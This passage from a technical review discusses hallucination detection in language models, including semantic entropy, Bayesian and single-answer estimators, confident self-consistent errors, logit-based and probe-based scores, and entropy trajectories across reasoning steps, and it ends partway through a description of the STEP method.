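For a single short answer, the method generates ten extra answers. Grouping them by meaning takes from 9 comparisons, if all ten mean the same, to 45, if all differ, and each comparison may require checking entailment in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues argued that grouping adds little time. Their judge was DeBERTa, a small model trained to classify pairs of sentences, and one comparison took less time than generating a single token with the main model. This argument does not apply to the main *Nature* experiments, which used GPT-3.5, a large language model, as the judge.

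The score also depends on how strictly the judge separates meanings. One of the *Nature* questions was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm formed two groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. A looser rule would have merged these answers, but it might also merge answers that differ in a way that matters to the person asking.

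Judges also make mistakes. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, they found that DeBERTa judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time for trivia and 95.5% for CoQA. Comparing each answer with only one member of a group assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A fallible judge can break this rule, and the groups then depend on the order of the answers.

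The sampling temperature matters too. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on trivia questions at 0.5, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues, who sampled at 1, report that their results were not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

### Estimating semantic entropy from fewer answers

With few samples, the discrete estimate tends to be too low, because it gives no probability to meanings that have not appeared yet. With a single answer it is always zero. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, replace it with a Bayesian estimate, which allows for unseen meanings. If there are K possible meanings and meaning i has appeared $c_i$ times, their belief about the true probabilities of the meanings is a Dirichlet distribution:

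$$(b_1, \dots, b_K) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha + c_1, \dots, \alpha + c_K)$$

Each draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a set of K probabilities that add up to 1. The constant α sets how much weight the distribution gives to meanings before any answers are sampled. The estimate of semantic entropy is the average entropy over all such draws.

Suppose there are two possible meanings, α is 1, and two sampled answers both mean Paris. The discrete estimate is zero, but the Bayesian estimate is 0.46 nats, because two answers are weak evidence that the other meaning is rare. After ten answers that all mean Paris, the Bayesian estimate falls to 0.25 nats.

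The method then uses the probabilities of the sampled strings to set a minimum probability for each meaning, equal to the total probability of the distinct sampled strings that express it. If the model gave the string "Paris" a probability of 0.95, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.95, and with two possible meanings the entropy cannot exceed 0.20. The method excludes draws that violate such limits from the average. The number of possible meanings is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 separate questions for each model and question set to estimate how it varies. These questions need sampled answers, but the answers do not have to be marked for correctness.

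The algorithm keeps sampling until the variance of the belief falls below a chosen threshold, so questions with scattered answers get more samples than questions with consistent ones. With this rule, the method needed on average 59% as many samples as the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC.

Ciosek and colleagues also tested fixed numbers of samples on three models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, and four question sets. Averaging the AUROC over the twelve combinations gives:

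| Answers sampled | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Most of the gain comes with one or two samples, and by five the two estimates are close. The team also found two bugs in the code behind the *Nature* paper. The code occasionally put identical answers into different groups, because DeBERTa did not always classify a string as entailing itself. It also left out the probability of the token that ends an answer.

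Another way to reduce the computation needed for sampling is to make each sample more informative. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) proposes steering the model towards answers that are likely but differ in meaning. Other researchers avoid sampling at test time by training probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states.

### The case for a single answer

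Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that a good measure of uncertainty needs only one generated answer. They start from scoring rules, which penalise a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty. They turn a rule into an uncertainty measure by treating the model's distribution as the forecast and an answer sampled from the same model as the outcome, then taking the expected penalty.

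Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative log-probability of the sampled answer, and its expected value is the entropy over complete answers. Applied to groups of answers, the same rule gives semantic entropy. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the sampled answer is the most probable one, y*, and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is then

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

Ranking questions by this quantity is the same as ranking them by −log p(y*), the negative log-probability of the most probable answer. Finding that answer exactly would require a search through every possible string, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding and call the result G-NLL:

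$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Apart from the minus sign and the logarithm, this is the probability of the whole greedy answer, with no correction for length.

The derivation shows that sequence probability is more than an ad hoc baseline, but it does not show that the zero-one rule is the better choice. That rule considers only the most probable answer and ignores meaning. In the Paris example, −log p(y*) is 0.69 whether the answer with probability 0.4 is "It's Paris" or "Rome". Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Using the probability of the most probable meaning would avoid the problem, but estimating that probability would again require several samples.

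They also argue that the largest probability takes fewer random samples to estimate than entropy does. Estimating the largest probability only requires drawing one answer whose probability is close to the maximum. If such answers make up 30% of the distribution, ten samples will include at least one with a probability of about 97%. For entropy, the number of samples their guarantee requires grows with the square of the range of log-probabilities. With a range of 20 nats, it takes about 740 samples to be 95% sure of an error below 1 nat. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer samples may be enough. It also applies to entropy over strings, and semantic entropy is easier to estimate because answers usually have far fewer meanings than wordings.

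Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three question sets, asking for both short phrases and full sentences. The competing scores used ten samples each. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy and 0.677 for entropy over strings. It had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 settings with short answers but in only 3 of the 6 with full sentences, where a model has more ways to word the same answer. The likelihood of a greedy answer also predicted correctness better than that of a randomly sampled one. Beam search, which explores several continuations to find a more probable answer, improved the results only slightly.

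### Conflicting results

In tests by Aichberger and colleagues, discrete semantic entropy scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on full-sentence answers, far below the 0.79 reported in *Nature*, even though the *Nature* paper also used all three of their question sets. The two studies tested different models, and Aichberger and colleagues graded full-sentence answers with Llama 3.1 70B instead of GPT-4. Either difference could explain part of the gap, so the advantage of semantic entropy over simpler scores seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

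Ciosek and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In their tests, the likelihood of a single low-temperature answer scored 0.64 on average, and discrete semantic entropy with five samples beat it in all twelve combinations. They sampled that answer at temperature 0.1 instead of decoding greedily, which should make little difference. More strangely, their Bayesian estimate averaged 0.70 with one sample, even though its only information about a particular question was the probability of that one answer. The likelihood of a random answer thus did better than that of a near-greedy answer, contrary to what Aichberger and colleagues found. Ciosek and colleagues may have computed the two likelihoods differently, so their results are weak evidence against G-NLL.

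Some alternatives challenge semantic entropy by measuring similarity in degrees. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) compares semantic entropy with a spectral score, which treats the sampled answers as points in a network and links them by similarity. If every pair of answers were either identical in meaning or unrelated, the score would equal the number of groups. Partial similarity gives values between whole numbers, so a full date and the year alone need not count as two meanings.

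The spectral score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for all four models on both trivia and CoQA, by 0.01 to 0.04. On CoQA, semantic entropy was the weakest of the four existing scores for three of the models. All the AUROCs are high, up to 0.96 on trivia, but the marking rule inflates them. Li and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and counted the question as safe only if at least 18 overlapped enough with the reference answer. A question with mixed right and wrong answers therefore counted as a hallucination, and that same mixture raises any score based on disagreement.

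*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports the least favourable result, from tests on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy gave higher uncertainty to correct answers than to hallucinated ones, while asking the model to evaluate its own answer did best, with an AUROC of 0.688. The benchmark has only 50 questions in each of three subject areas, and hallucination rates differ between areas by a factor of up to 37. If the area with the most hallucinations also had the most uniform answers, combining the areas could produce the reversed ranking even if semantic entropy worked within each one.

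## Wrong answers given with low entropy

Entropy can flag an error only if the model gives some probability to other outputs. If a model gives a false answer with probability 1, its token entropy and semantic entropy are both zero and its perplexity is 1, the same as for a true answer given with probability 1. No other score calculated only from the output probabilities can distinguish the two answers, because equal probabilities produce equal scores. Drawing more samples doesn't help, since they all repeat the same answer.

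A small sample can hide uncertainty in the model's distribution. An answer with probability 0.9 appears in all ten samples about 35% of the time. Discrete semantic entropy is then zero, though the token probabilities or a larger sample would reveal the uncertainty. In a confident error, the distribution itself contains little uncertainty. Even a well-calibrated model makes such errors. Of the answers it gives with probability 0.95, one in twenty is wrong, and its probability doesn't distinguish it from the other nineteen.

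These errors are common on some question sets. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) examined questions where all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong on a set of Chinese factual questions and 25% on English trivia. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, a larger model from Baidu, the figures were 23% and 14%.

### Errors that survive resampling

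Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all share its meaning. They counted such errors in nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of errors as models grow.

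The team then compared detection methods on four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science. For each model and question set, they built two test sets with the same number of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones.

| Score | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
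| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The semantic entropy result follows almost entirely from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose errors where all the samples agreed, so correct answers could only tie with them or look more uncertain, which puts the AUROC at or below about 0.5. The drops in the other rows are more informative because Tan and colleagues did not use those scores to select the errors.

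An error that persists across repeated samples may still disappear when the question is reworded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if at least one equivalent wording of the question gets a correct answer, and a "confabulation" if the model answers every wording incorrectly without expressing uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change from sample to sample.

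### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

A model might be certain of a falsehood simply because it learned the falsehood. Two studies led by Adi Simhi of the Technion in Israel try to exclude this case by testing only questions that the model can answer. The first is by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and the second, which extends it, is by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*. Both use trivia questions and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and both follow the same procedure:

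1. The model sees three solved examples and answers the question six times, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5. It counts as knowing the answer only if all six attempts match the reference exactly.
2. The researchers ask the question again after a different introduction, with one solved example.
3. They keep the cases where the model's greedy answer is now wrong.
4. They measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer and compare it with a threshold.

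*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* uses two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students, Alice and Bob, need only a bare pass in a hard test. *HACK* adds personas, direct instructions to be accurate, and 56 prompts meant to resemble ordinary use. Between 4% and 14% of known answers turned into errors, depending on the model, question set and type of prompt. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. When told to be truthful and meticulous, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

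Six correct answers out of six are good evidence of knowledge, but *HACK* also tested for it using the model's internal activations. It computed the average difference between activations on correct and wrong answers, then added that difference to the activations while the model answered. This technique, called steering, supplies no outside facts, so it should work mainly where the model already has the answer. On trivia, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions the model had failed six times out of six. But it left most errors on known questions uncorrected, so it cannot confirm that the model knew the answer in each case.

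Both studies measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples. For each measure, they choose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes in separating right from wrong answers:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \, \bigl[\, W(t) + R(t) \,\bigr]$$

Here $W(t)$ is the number of wrong answers with certainty above $t$, and $R(t)$ is the number of correct answers with certainty below $t$. The researchers use equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. In the natural mix, where errors are rare, the best threshold would be lower and more errors would count as certain.

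In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, prompt and measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found 10% to 40%. These high-certainty errors are a much smaller share of all known questions. With realistic prompts, Mistral 7B got about 9% of known questions from Natural Questions wrong, and about 40% of those errors were high-certainty by first-token probability, which is roughly 4% of the known questions. On trivia, the figure is about 1%.

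Any measure that separates right from wrong answers imperfectly will place some errors above the certainty threshold, so a percentage above zero is unsurprising. Simhi and colleagues tested whether these errors have something in common besides the score by comparing the high-certainty errors under the child prompt with those under the Alice-and-Bob prompt. For Mistral 7B on trivia, 28% of the high-certainty errors found under either prompt appeared under both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. But the least certain errors also recurred, with an overlap of 23%. In the three base models, most of the recurrence is not specific to high-certainty errors. The difference is clearer in the versions trained to follow instructions, where high-certainty errors overlapped by 18% to 36% and the least certain by 10% to 19%.

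Some of these errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. Of the six examples printed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, two are arguably right. One model changed its answer for who played the mother in *Lost in Space* from June Lockhart (1960s series) to Molly Parker (2018 remake). Another switched from "biodiversity" to "species richness", the more exact term for the number of species in an area. Models tend to be certain of correct answers, so correct answers that the marking rule rejects would be concentrated in the high-certainty group. The researchers filtered out synonyms and near matches, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. In *HACK*, they also checked 40 errors by hand and found one marking mistake, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate several times higher.

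Other examples are plain mistakes. In the knowledge test, the instruction-tuned Llama correctly answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but under the child prompt it answered "hydrogen gas", with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of nearly zero.

### Claims that follow a fabrication

A guess in a long answer can lead to confident errors later, because the model predicts each new word from text that includes the guess. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied this "snowballing" in open models, using Claude with web search to mark each factual claim as supported or unsupported. In answers containing both kinds of claim, an unsupported claim was more likely after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two probabilities rose from 1.08 for Qwen3-0.6B to 1.71 for Qwen3-8B.

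Chakrabarti compares the model's next-token probabilities, $p_M$, with those of a larger reference model, $p_O$. For a candidate token x, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

Its average square over tokens drawn from the smaller model has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\right)^2 + \text{Var}[\delta]$$

The first part is the squared average disagreement, and the second is the variance of the disagreement across candidate tokens. Calculating the variance requires the reference model's probabilities, so it can't be calculated from $p_M$ alone, though a score based on $p_M$ could still be correlated with it. Token entropy and both kinds of disagreement rise together at the first unsupported claim, but entropy loses half of its rise in less than one token, while the disagreement takes about three to five tokens.

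Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, comparing the first claim in each run of consecutive unsupported claims with the rest of the run. The first claims had an average semantic entropy of 0.26 to 0.37 nats, depending on the model. The later claims averaged 0.17 to 0.26 nats, 28% to 34% lower within each model, and were nearly four times as numerous.

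This is weaker evidence than it appears that the method can't detect these errors. The method draws 25 other answers to the original prompt, and a second model judges whether each one supports the later claim, contradicts it or is neutral. These answers are generated from the prompt alone, so they don't contain the false claim that the original answer was building on, and most may never mention the later one. If 24 answers are neutral and one contradicts the later claim, the entropy is 0.17 nats, the same as the average for later claims in the largest model tested. Low entropy could therefore result from the claim being obscure, so it doesn't show that the model would repeat the claim.

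The study also does not report semantic entropy for supported claims. If their entropy also falls in later parts of an answer, semantic entropy may rank true and false claims no worse there. Chakrabarti does not claim to have built a better detector than semantic entropy and leaves a direct comparison open.

### Ranking unanimous answers by their logits

Ma and colleagues address the problem of zero entropy by using the logits instead of the probabilities. Softmax discards the logits' overall level, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10. If higher logits mean that a model has seen more relevant training data, this lost information could help distinguish between two answers that both have zero entropy.

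Semantic Energy samples n answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then takes the negative logit of each token the model wrote, called its energy by analogy with physics. The uncertainty of an answer in group $C_k$ is

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x^{(i)} \in C_k} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z\left(x_t^{(i)}\right)$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer i and $z$ is a token's logit. Lower values mean more confidence. Suppose that ten answers to one question all agree and have an average logit of 20, and that ten answers to another also agree but average 15. Semantic entropy is zero for both, while the energies are −20 and −15. If only six of the ten answers in the first case shared a meaning, that group's energy would be −12.

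The AUROC on questions with unanimous answers rose above chance in all four tests:

| Model and questions | All questions: semantic entropy | All questions: Semantic Energy | Unanimous answers: semantic entropy | Unanimous answers: Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE, Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
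| ERNIE, trivia | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.658 |

Unanimous answers can be ranked, but not well. Their FPR95 was 80% to 88%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers would also accept most of the wrong ones.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the level of the logits. By the definition of softmax,

$$-z(x_t) = -\log p(x_t) - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The first term on the right, averaged over an answer, is the logarithm of perplexity. Only the second term contains information that softmax removes. Perplexity might also have ranked unanimous answers, since their token probabilities can differ, but Ma and colleagues compare their method only with semantic entropy. Testing perplexity on the same questions would show whether it can rank them.

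Ma and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that the training objective gives no meaning to the overall level of the logits. The objective depends only on the model's probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit leaves these unchanged. The researchers suggest that initialisation and regularisation, the training settings that keep a model's weights from growing too large, indirectly make the level informative. How informative it is may then vary from model to model.

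### Whether the hidden states still differ

Because the output loses some of the information in the last hidden state, two answers with identical output probabilities can have different hidden states. The hidden states could therefore contain a signal of error that the probabilities lack, but this doesn't show that they do. A model that has thoroughly learned a common misconception might process it just as it processes a fact.

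*HACK* provides some evidence that hidden states carry a signal of these errors. Simhi and colleagues measured how many high-certainty errors each method could stop on questions the model knew the answer to. Prompts asking the model to reconsider did worst. Two scores based on sampled answers did better, and a linear probe on the hidden state after layer 15 did better still. The probe did only slightly worse on high-certainty errors than on errors in general, and adding more high-certainty errors to its training data gave a further small gain. The comparison favors the probe, because the researchers chose these errors for their high certainty, which puts any method based on certainty at a disadvantage. These errors are also the most likely to leave an internal trace, since the model can produce the right answer under another prompt.

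The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied include cases where the model may never have known the answer. Their probes still reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86 on these errors, well above chance but lower than on errors that vary. They then gave the question and answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's hidden states. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.93. Different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

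For science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the model's own hidden states scored 0.825, and a probe on those of a smaller second model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored nearly as high, at 0.813. The first probe may therefore be detecting something that any model's hidden states could reflect, such as an obscure topic or an implausible answer, instead of Qwen's own uncertainty. A stricter test would match right and wrong answers on output confidence before looking for internal differences, as researchers have done with the path of layer updates.

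## Entropy across the steps of a reasoning trace

When a model writes out a reasoning trace, a tester can measure its uncertainty at many points instead of only at the end. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) measured entropy after each step of a trace and concluded that a correct answer is more likely if entropy never rises, but that the total fall in entropy does not predict correctness. In a larger reproduction, the first result held, but the second held only in some settings. Entropy at the last step usually ranked answers better than either the absence of rises or the total fall.

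### Measuring entropy after each step

Zhao's main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes one trace per question, and the method splits each trace into an average of 4.9 steps. From the end of each step, the model completes the solution five times at temperature 0.7, using at most 150 tokens each time. The entropy after step k, $H_k$, is the discrete semantic entropy of the five final answers. The answers are numbers, so the method can group them without a second model.

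The values $H_0, H_1, \dots, H_N$ form an entropy trajectory, which starts after the first step. Zhao summarises it in three ways:

- The total drop is $H_0 - H_N$.
- The violation count is the number of steps at which entropy rises by more than 0.01 nats.
- The monotone flag marks traces with a violation count of zero. Entropy may stay level in these traces.

Four invented trajectories show how the summaries differ:

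| Entropy after each step | Monotone | Violations | Total drop | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33, 0.95, 0.50, 0 | yes | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1.33, 0, 0.67, 0 | no | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.33, 1.33, 1.05, 0.95 | yes | 0 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

With only five completions, a violation can occur by chance. Suppose a model gives the same answer with probability 0.9 after every step, so its uncertainty never changes. All five completions agree 59% of the time. The chance that they agree after one step and disagree after the next, which counts as a violation, is 24%. If the model gave that answer with probability 0.99, the chance of a violation would be 5%. The violation count therefore partly measures how uncertain the model is throughout, even if its uncertainty never rises.

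### The original results

Zhao began with a pilot of 300 questions from GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. The 221 monotone traces were right 68.8% of the time and the other 79 were right 46.8% of the time, a gap of 21.9 percentage points. The total drop had a rank correlation of −0.059 with correctness, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Larger runs covered all of GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems:

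| Violations | GSM8K: traces | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH-500: traces | MATH-500: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (monotone) | 898 | 93.2% | 135 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 302 | 86.4% | 173 | 43.4% |
| 2 | 83 | 72.3% | 120 | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 36 | 63.9% | 72 | 9.7% |

Monotone traces were more accurate than the other traces as a group, by 11.5 percentage points on GSM8K and 33.3 on MATH-500. In a separate test of Mistral 7B on 300 GSM8K questions, the gap was 34.7 points.

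The pilot is the weakest part of the evidence and the only run for which Zhao reports the total drop. Three repeats with other random seeds gave gaps of 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points, all well below 21.9. The model was also right on only 63% of the pilot questions, compared with about 90% of the full set. A random sample of 300 should differ from the full set by only a few points, so the pilot probably differed in some other way.

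Even in the pilot, the flag had little advantage over simpler scores. Of the 221 traces ranked best by each method, 68.8% were correct using the flag, compared with 65.6% using shortest length and 65.2% using lowest final entropy. Their AURC values were nearly equal, at 0.311, 0.310 and 0.313. Generating three complete solutions per question and keeping the questions with the most agreement gave 70.6% accuracy and used 831 tokens per question, compared with about 1,500 for the flag.

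The average log-probability of the tokens in the first step had a rank correlation of 0.166 with correctness, close to the flag's 0.200, and it requires no extra completions. Zhao reports that confidence based on token probability becomes less calibrated at later steps, with the error rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. But this confidence stays near 0.81, so the error mostly reflects how far accuracy falls below that number. Only the longest traces have an eighth step, and they probably belong to harder questions, so the error may rise because the mix of questions changes.

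### A preregistered reproduction

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the experiment with four models on all of GSM8K and MATH-500. Cochran preregistered the study, fixing its hypotheses and criteria for success in a dated registration before the main runs. Zhao had released no code, so the procedures differ somewhat. Cochran generated the traces at temperature 0.7 instead of 0.1, split them at blank lines and allowed at most eight steps.

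In the table, the gap is the accuracy of monotone traces minus that of the others, in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Monotone traces | Gap | Total drop: correlation with correctness | AUROC: flag | AUROC: violation count | AUROC: final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 56.3% | 9.6 | −0.018 | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 14.6% | 27.5 | 0.414 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
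| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 69.3% | 20.7 | 0.030 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.5 | 0.163 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 51.1% | 21.9 | 0.126 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 15.7% | 21.9 | 0.370 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, GSM8K | 1.3% | 48.9 | 0.459 | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, MATH-500 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 0.379 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 |

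The gaps for Qwen, the original study's main model, are close to Zhao's full-scale results. The gap was statistically significant in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, and more violations were associated with lower accuracy in all eight. Among traces with at least one violation, the size of the largest rise in entropy was only weakly correlated with correctness (−0.14 to 0.03).

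The total drop in entropy was uninformative about correctness for Qwen on GSM8K, as in the pilot, but clearly predicted it on MATH-500. A plausible explanation is that the model is often confident from the start on easy questions, so its entropy can fall only slightly, whether its answer is right or wrong. On hard questions, most traces start with high entropy, so the drop mainly reflects how low the entropy is by the end.

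Cochran also checked whether a limit on trace length had produced the MATH-500 result. The 600-token limit had cut off 36% of Qwen's traces, and an unfinished trace tends to have both a high final entropy and a wrong answer. A 1,280-token limit cut off only 3.2%, and the correlation was no weaker.

The flag was of little use on the fourth model, which its developers had trained on long reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Long traces have more steps at which monotonicity can fail, and only 17 of the model's 1,319 GSM8K traces and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 traces were monotone, too few to compare meaningfully with the rest.

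This model's accuracy on GSM8K was 34%, which Cochran attributes to the token limit. But in an earlier sample of 50 questions, only 18% of its traces reached the limit, so the limit can't explain most of the errors. The 150-token completions may also have ended before the model stated an answer. If so, final entropy partly detected unfinished solutions, and its AUROC of 0.81 may be inflated.

### The final entropy and the label share samples

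Final entropy had a higher AUROC than the flag in all eight combinations. AUROC puts the flag at a disadvantage because its two values leave most pairs of answers tied. The violation count has more values, but final entropy still had a higher AUROC in seven of the eight combinations. By AURC, final entropy did better than the flag in six or seven, depending on how much of the curve the average covers.

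The comparison also favours final entropy because Cochran used the last five completions both to compute it and to mark the question. A question counted as right if the most common of the five answers was right. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of its completions and the same wrong answer in the rest. If all five happen to be right, the entropy is zero and the question counts as right, but if only two are right, the entropy is 0.67 and the question counts as wrong. The entropy then seems to have predicted the error, though both results came from the same chance draw.

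Cochran measured this effect by rerunning 100 MATH-500 questions with Qwen and marking the answer in the original trace instead. The two marking methods agreed on 85% of the questions. With the new marks, the AUROC of final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the flag stayed at 0.541 and the violation count at 0.660. The correlation for the total drop fell only from 0.350 to 0.315.

Final entropy still came first, but its lead over the violation count shrank from 0.112 to 0.038, which is too small to be reliable with 100 questions. If its AUROC fell by as much in the main experiment, it would drop below the flag on GSM8K but stay above it on MATH-500 for Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The evidence for final entropy is therefore much stronger on hard questions than on easy ones.

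The last measurement also varies slightly in position between traces. If a trace ends with its answer, the model usually adds nothing, so the last usable entropy comes from one step earlier. This happened in 65 of the 67 finished traces in the rerun, but in none of the 33 that hit the token limit.

### The uncertainty trace profile

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measure uncertainty at every token instead of after every step, using three quantities:

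- Token entropy.
- The product p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model wrote. It is highest when p is 0.5.
- The squared length of the gradient of p, which measures how much p would change if the model's weights changed slightly. The team uses it to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

The method also calculates a version of each quantity for the model's eventual answer, given the text so far, which produces six series per trace. Each series has five features: its average over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits. These 30 numbers form the uncertainty trace profile. A classifier trained on traces marked right or wrong turns the profile into a score, so the method requires labeled data.

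The team tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. With logistic regression, the AUROC on GSM8K ranged from 0.727 to 0.807. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, it ranged from 0.519 to 0.799, so for some models the profile was barely better than chance.

The main baseline was self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform, averaged over the trace. It scored 0.491 to 0.728 on GSM8K. The profile had an advantage because it is trained and self-certainty is not. A fairer comparison is with another trained method, which classifies traces using a graph of the model's internal computation. It had reached 0.702 on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.783 for the profile.

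It is unclear how much the shape of the trajectory contributes to the classifier's performance. Uncertainty in wrong traces was generally higher throughout and declined less, so the averages alone might account for most of that performance. Grünefeld and colleagues compare the classifier's weights on averages and slopes, but they do not report its AUROC without the slopes. Their descriptions of the shape also conflict. According to the abstract, uncertainty declines less linearly in correct traces, but the detailed results show the opposite for Llama 3.1 and a reversal in models trained to reason.

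They also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K from the first 300 tokens, and suggest that errors can be detected early. But Zhao's GSM8K traces averaged 235 tokens, so the first 300 tokens may often include the entire solution.

### The probability of the chosen answer at each step

Entropy measures how concentrated the probability is across answers, but not which answer is most likely. If four of five completions answer 12 after one step and four of five answer 18 after the next, the entropy is 0.50 nats both times, though the most common answer has changed. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models and found that traces with similar entropy trajectories can differ substantially in how probability moves between answers.

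STEP, a method from Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, avoids this problem by tracking one answer. It applies to questions with a fixed set of options. After the model has written its reasoning and chosen an option, STEP cuts the text after each step, adds "Final Answer:" and runs the model once to read the logits of the option letters. A softmax over these logits gives $q_i^*$, the probability after step i of the option that the model eventually chose. The best of three scores is a weighted average over the T steps:

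$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lambda_i\, q_i^*, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{e^{\beta i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{\beta j/T}}$$

A positive β gives later steps more weight, and a β of zero gives the plain average, which is the second score. The third score uses the gap between the two most probable options at each step. All three require access to the model's logits, but no labels or extra generated text.

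The table gives AUROCs for the weighted score and two baselines. The "share of steps" baseline is the fraction of steps at which the chosen option was already the most probable, regardless of the margin.

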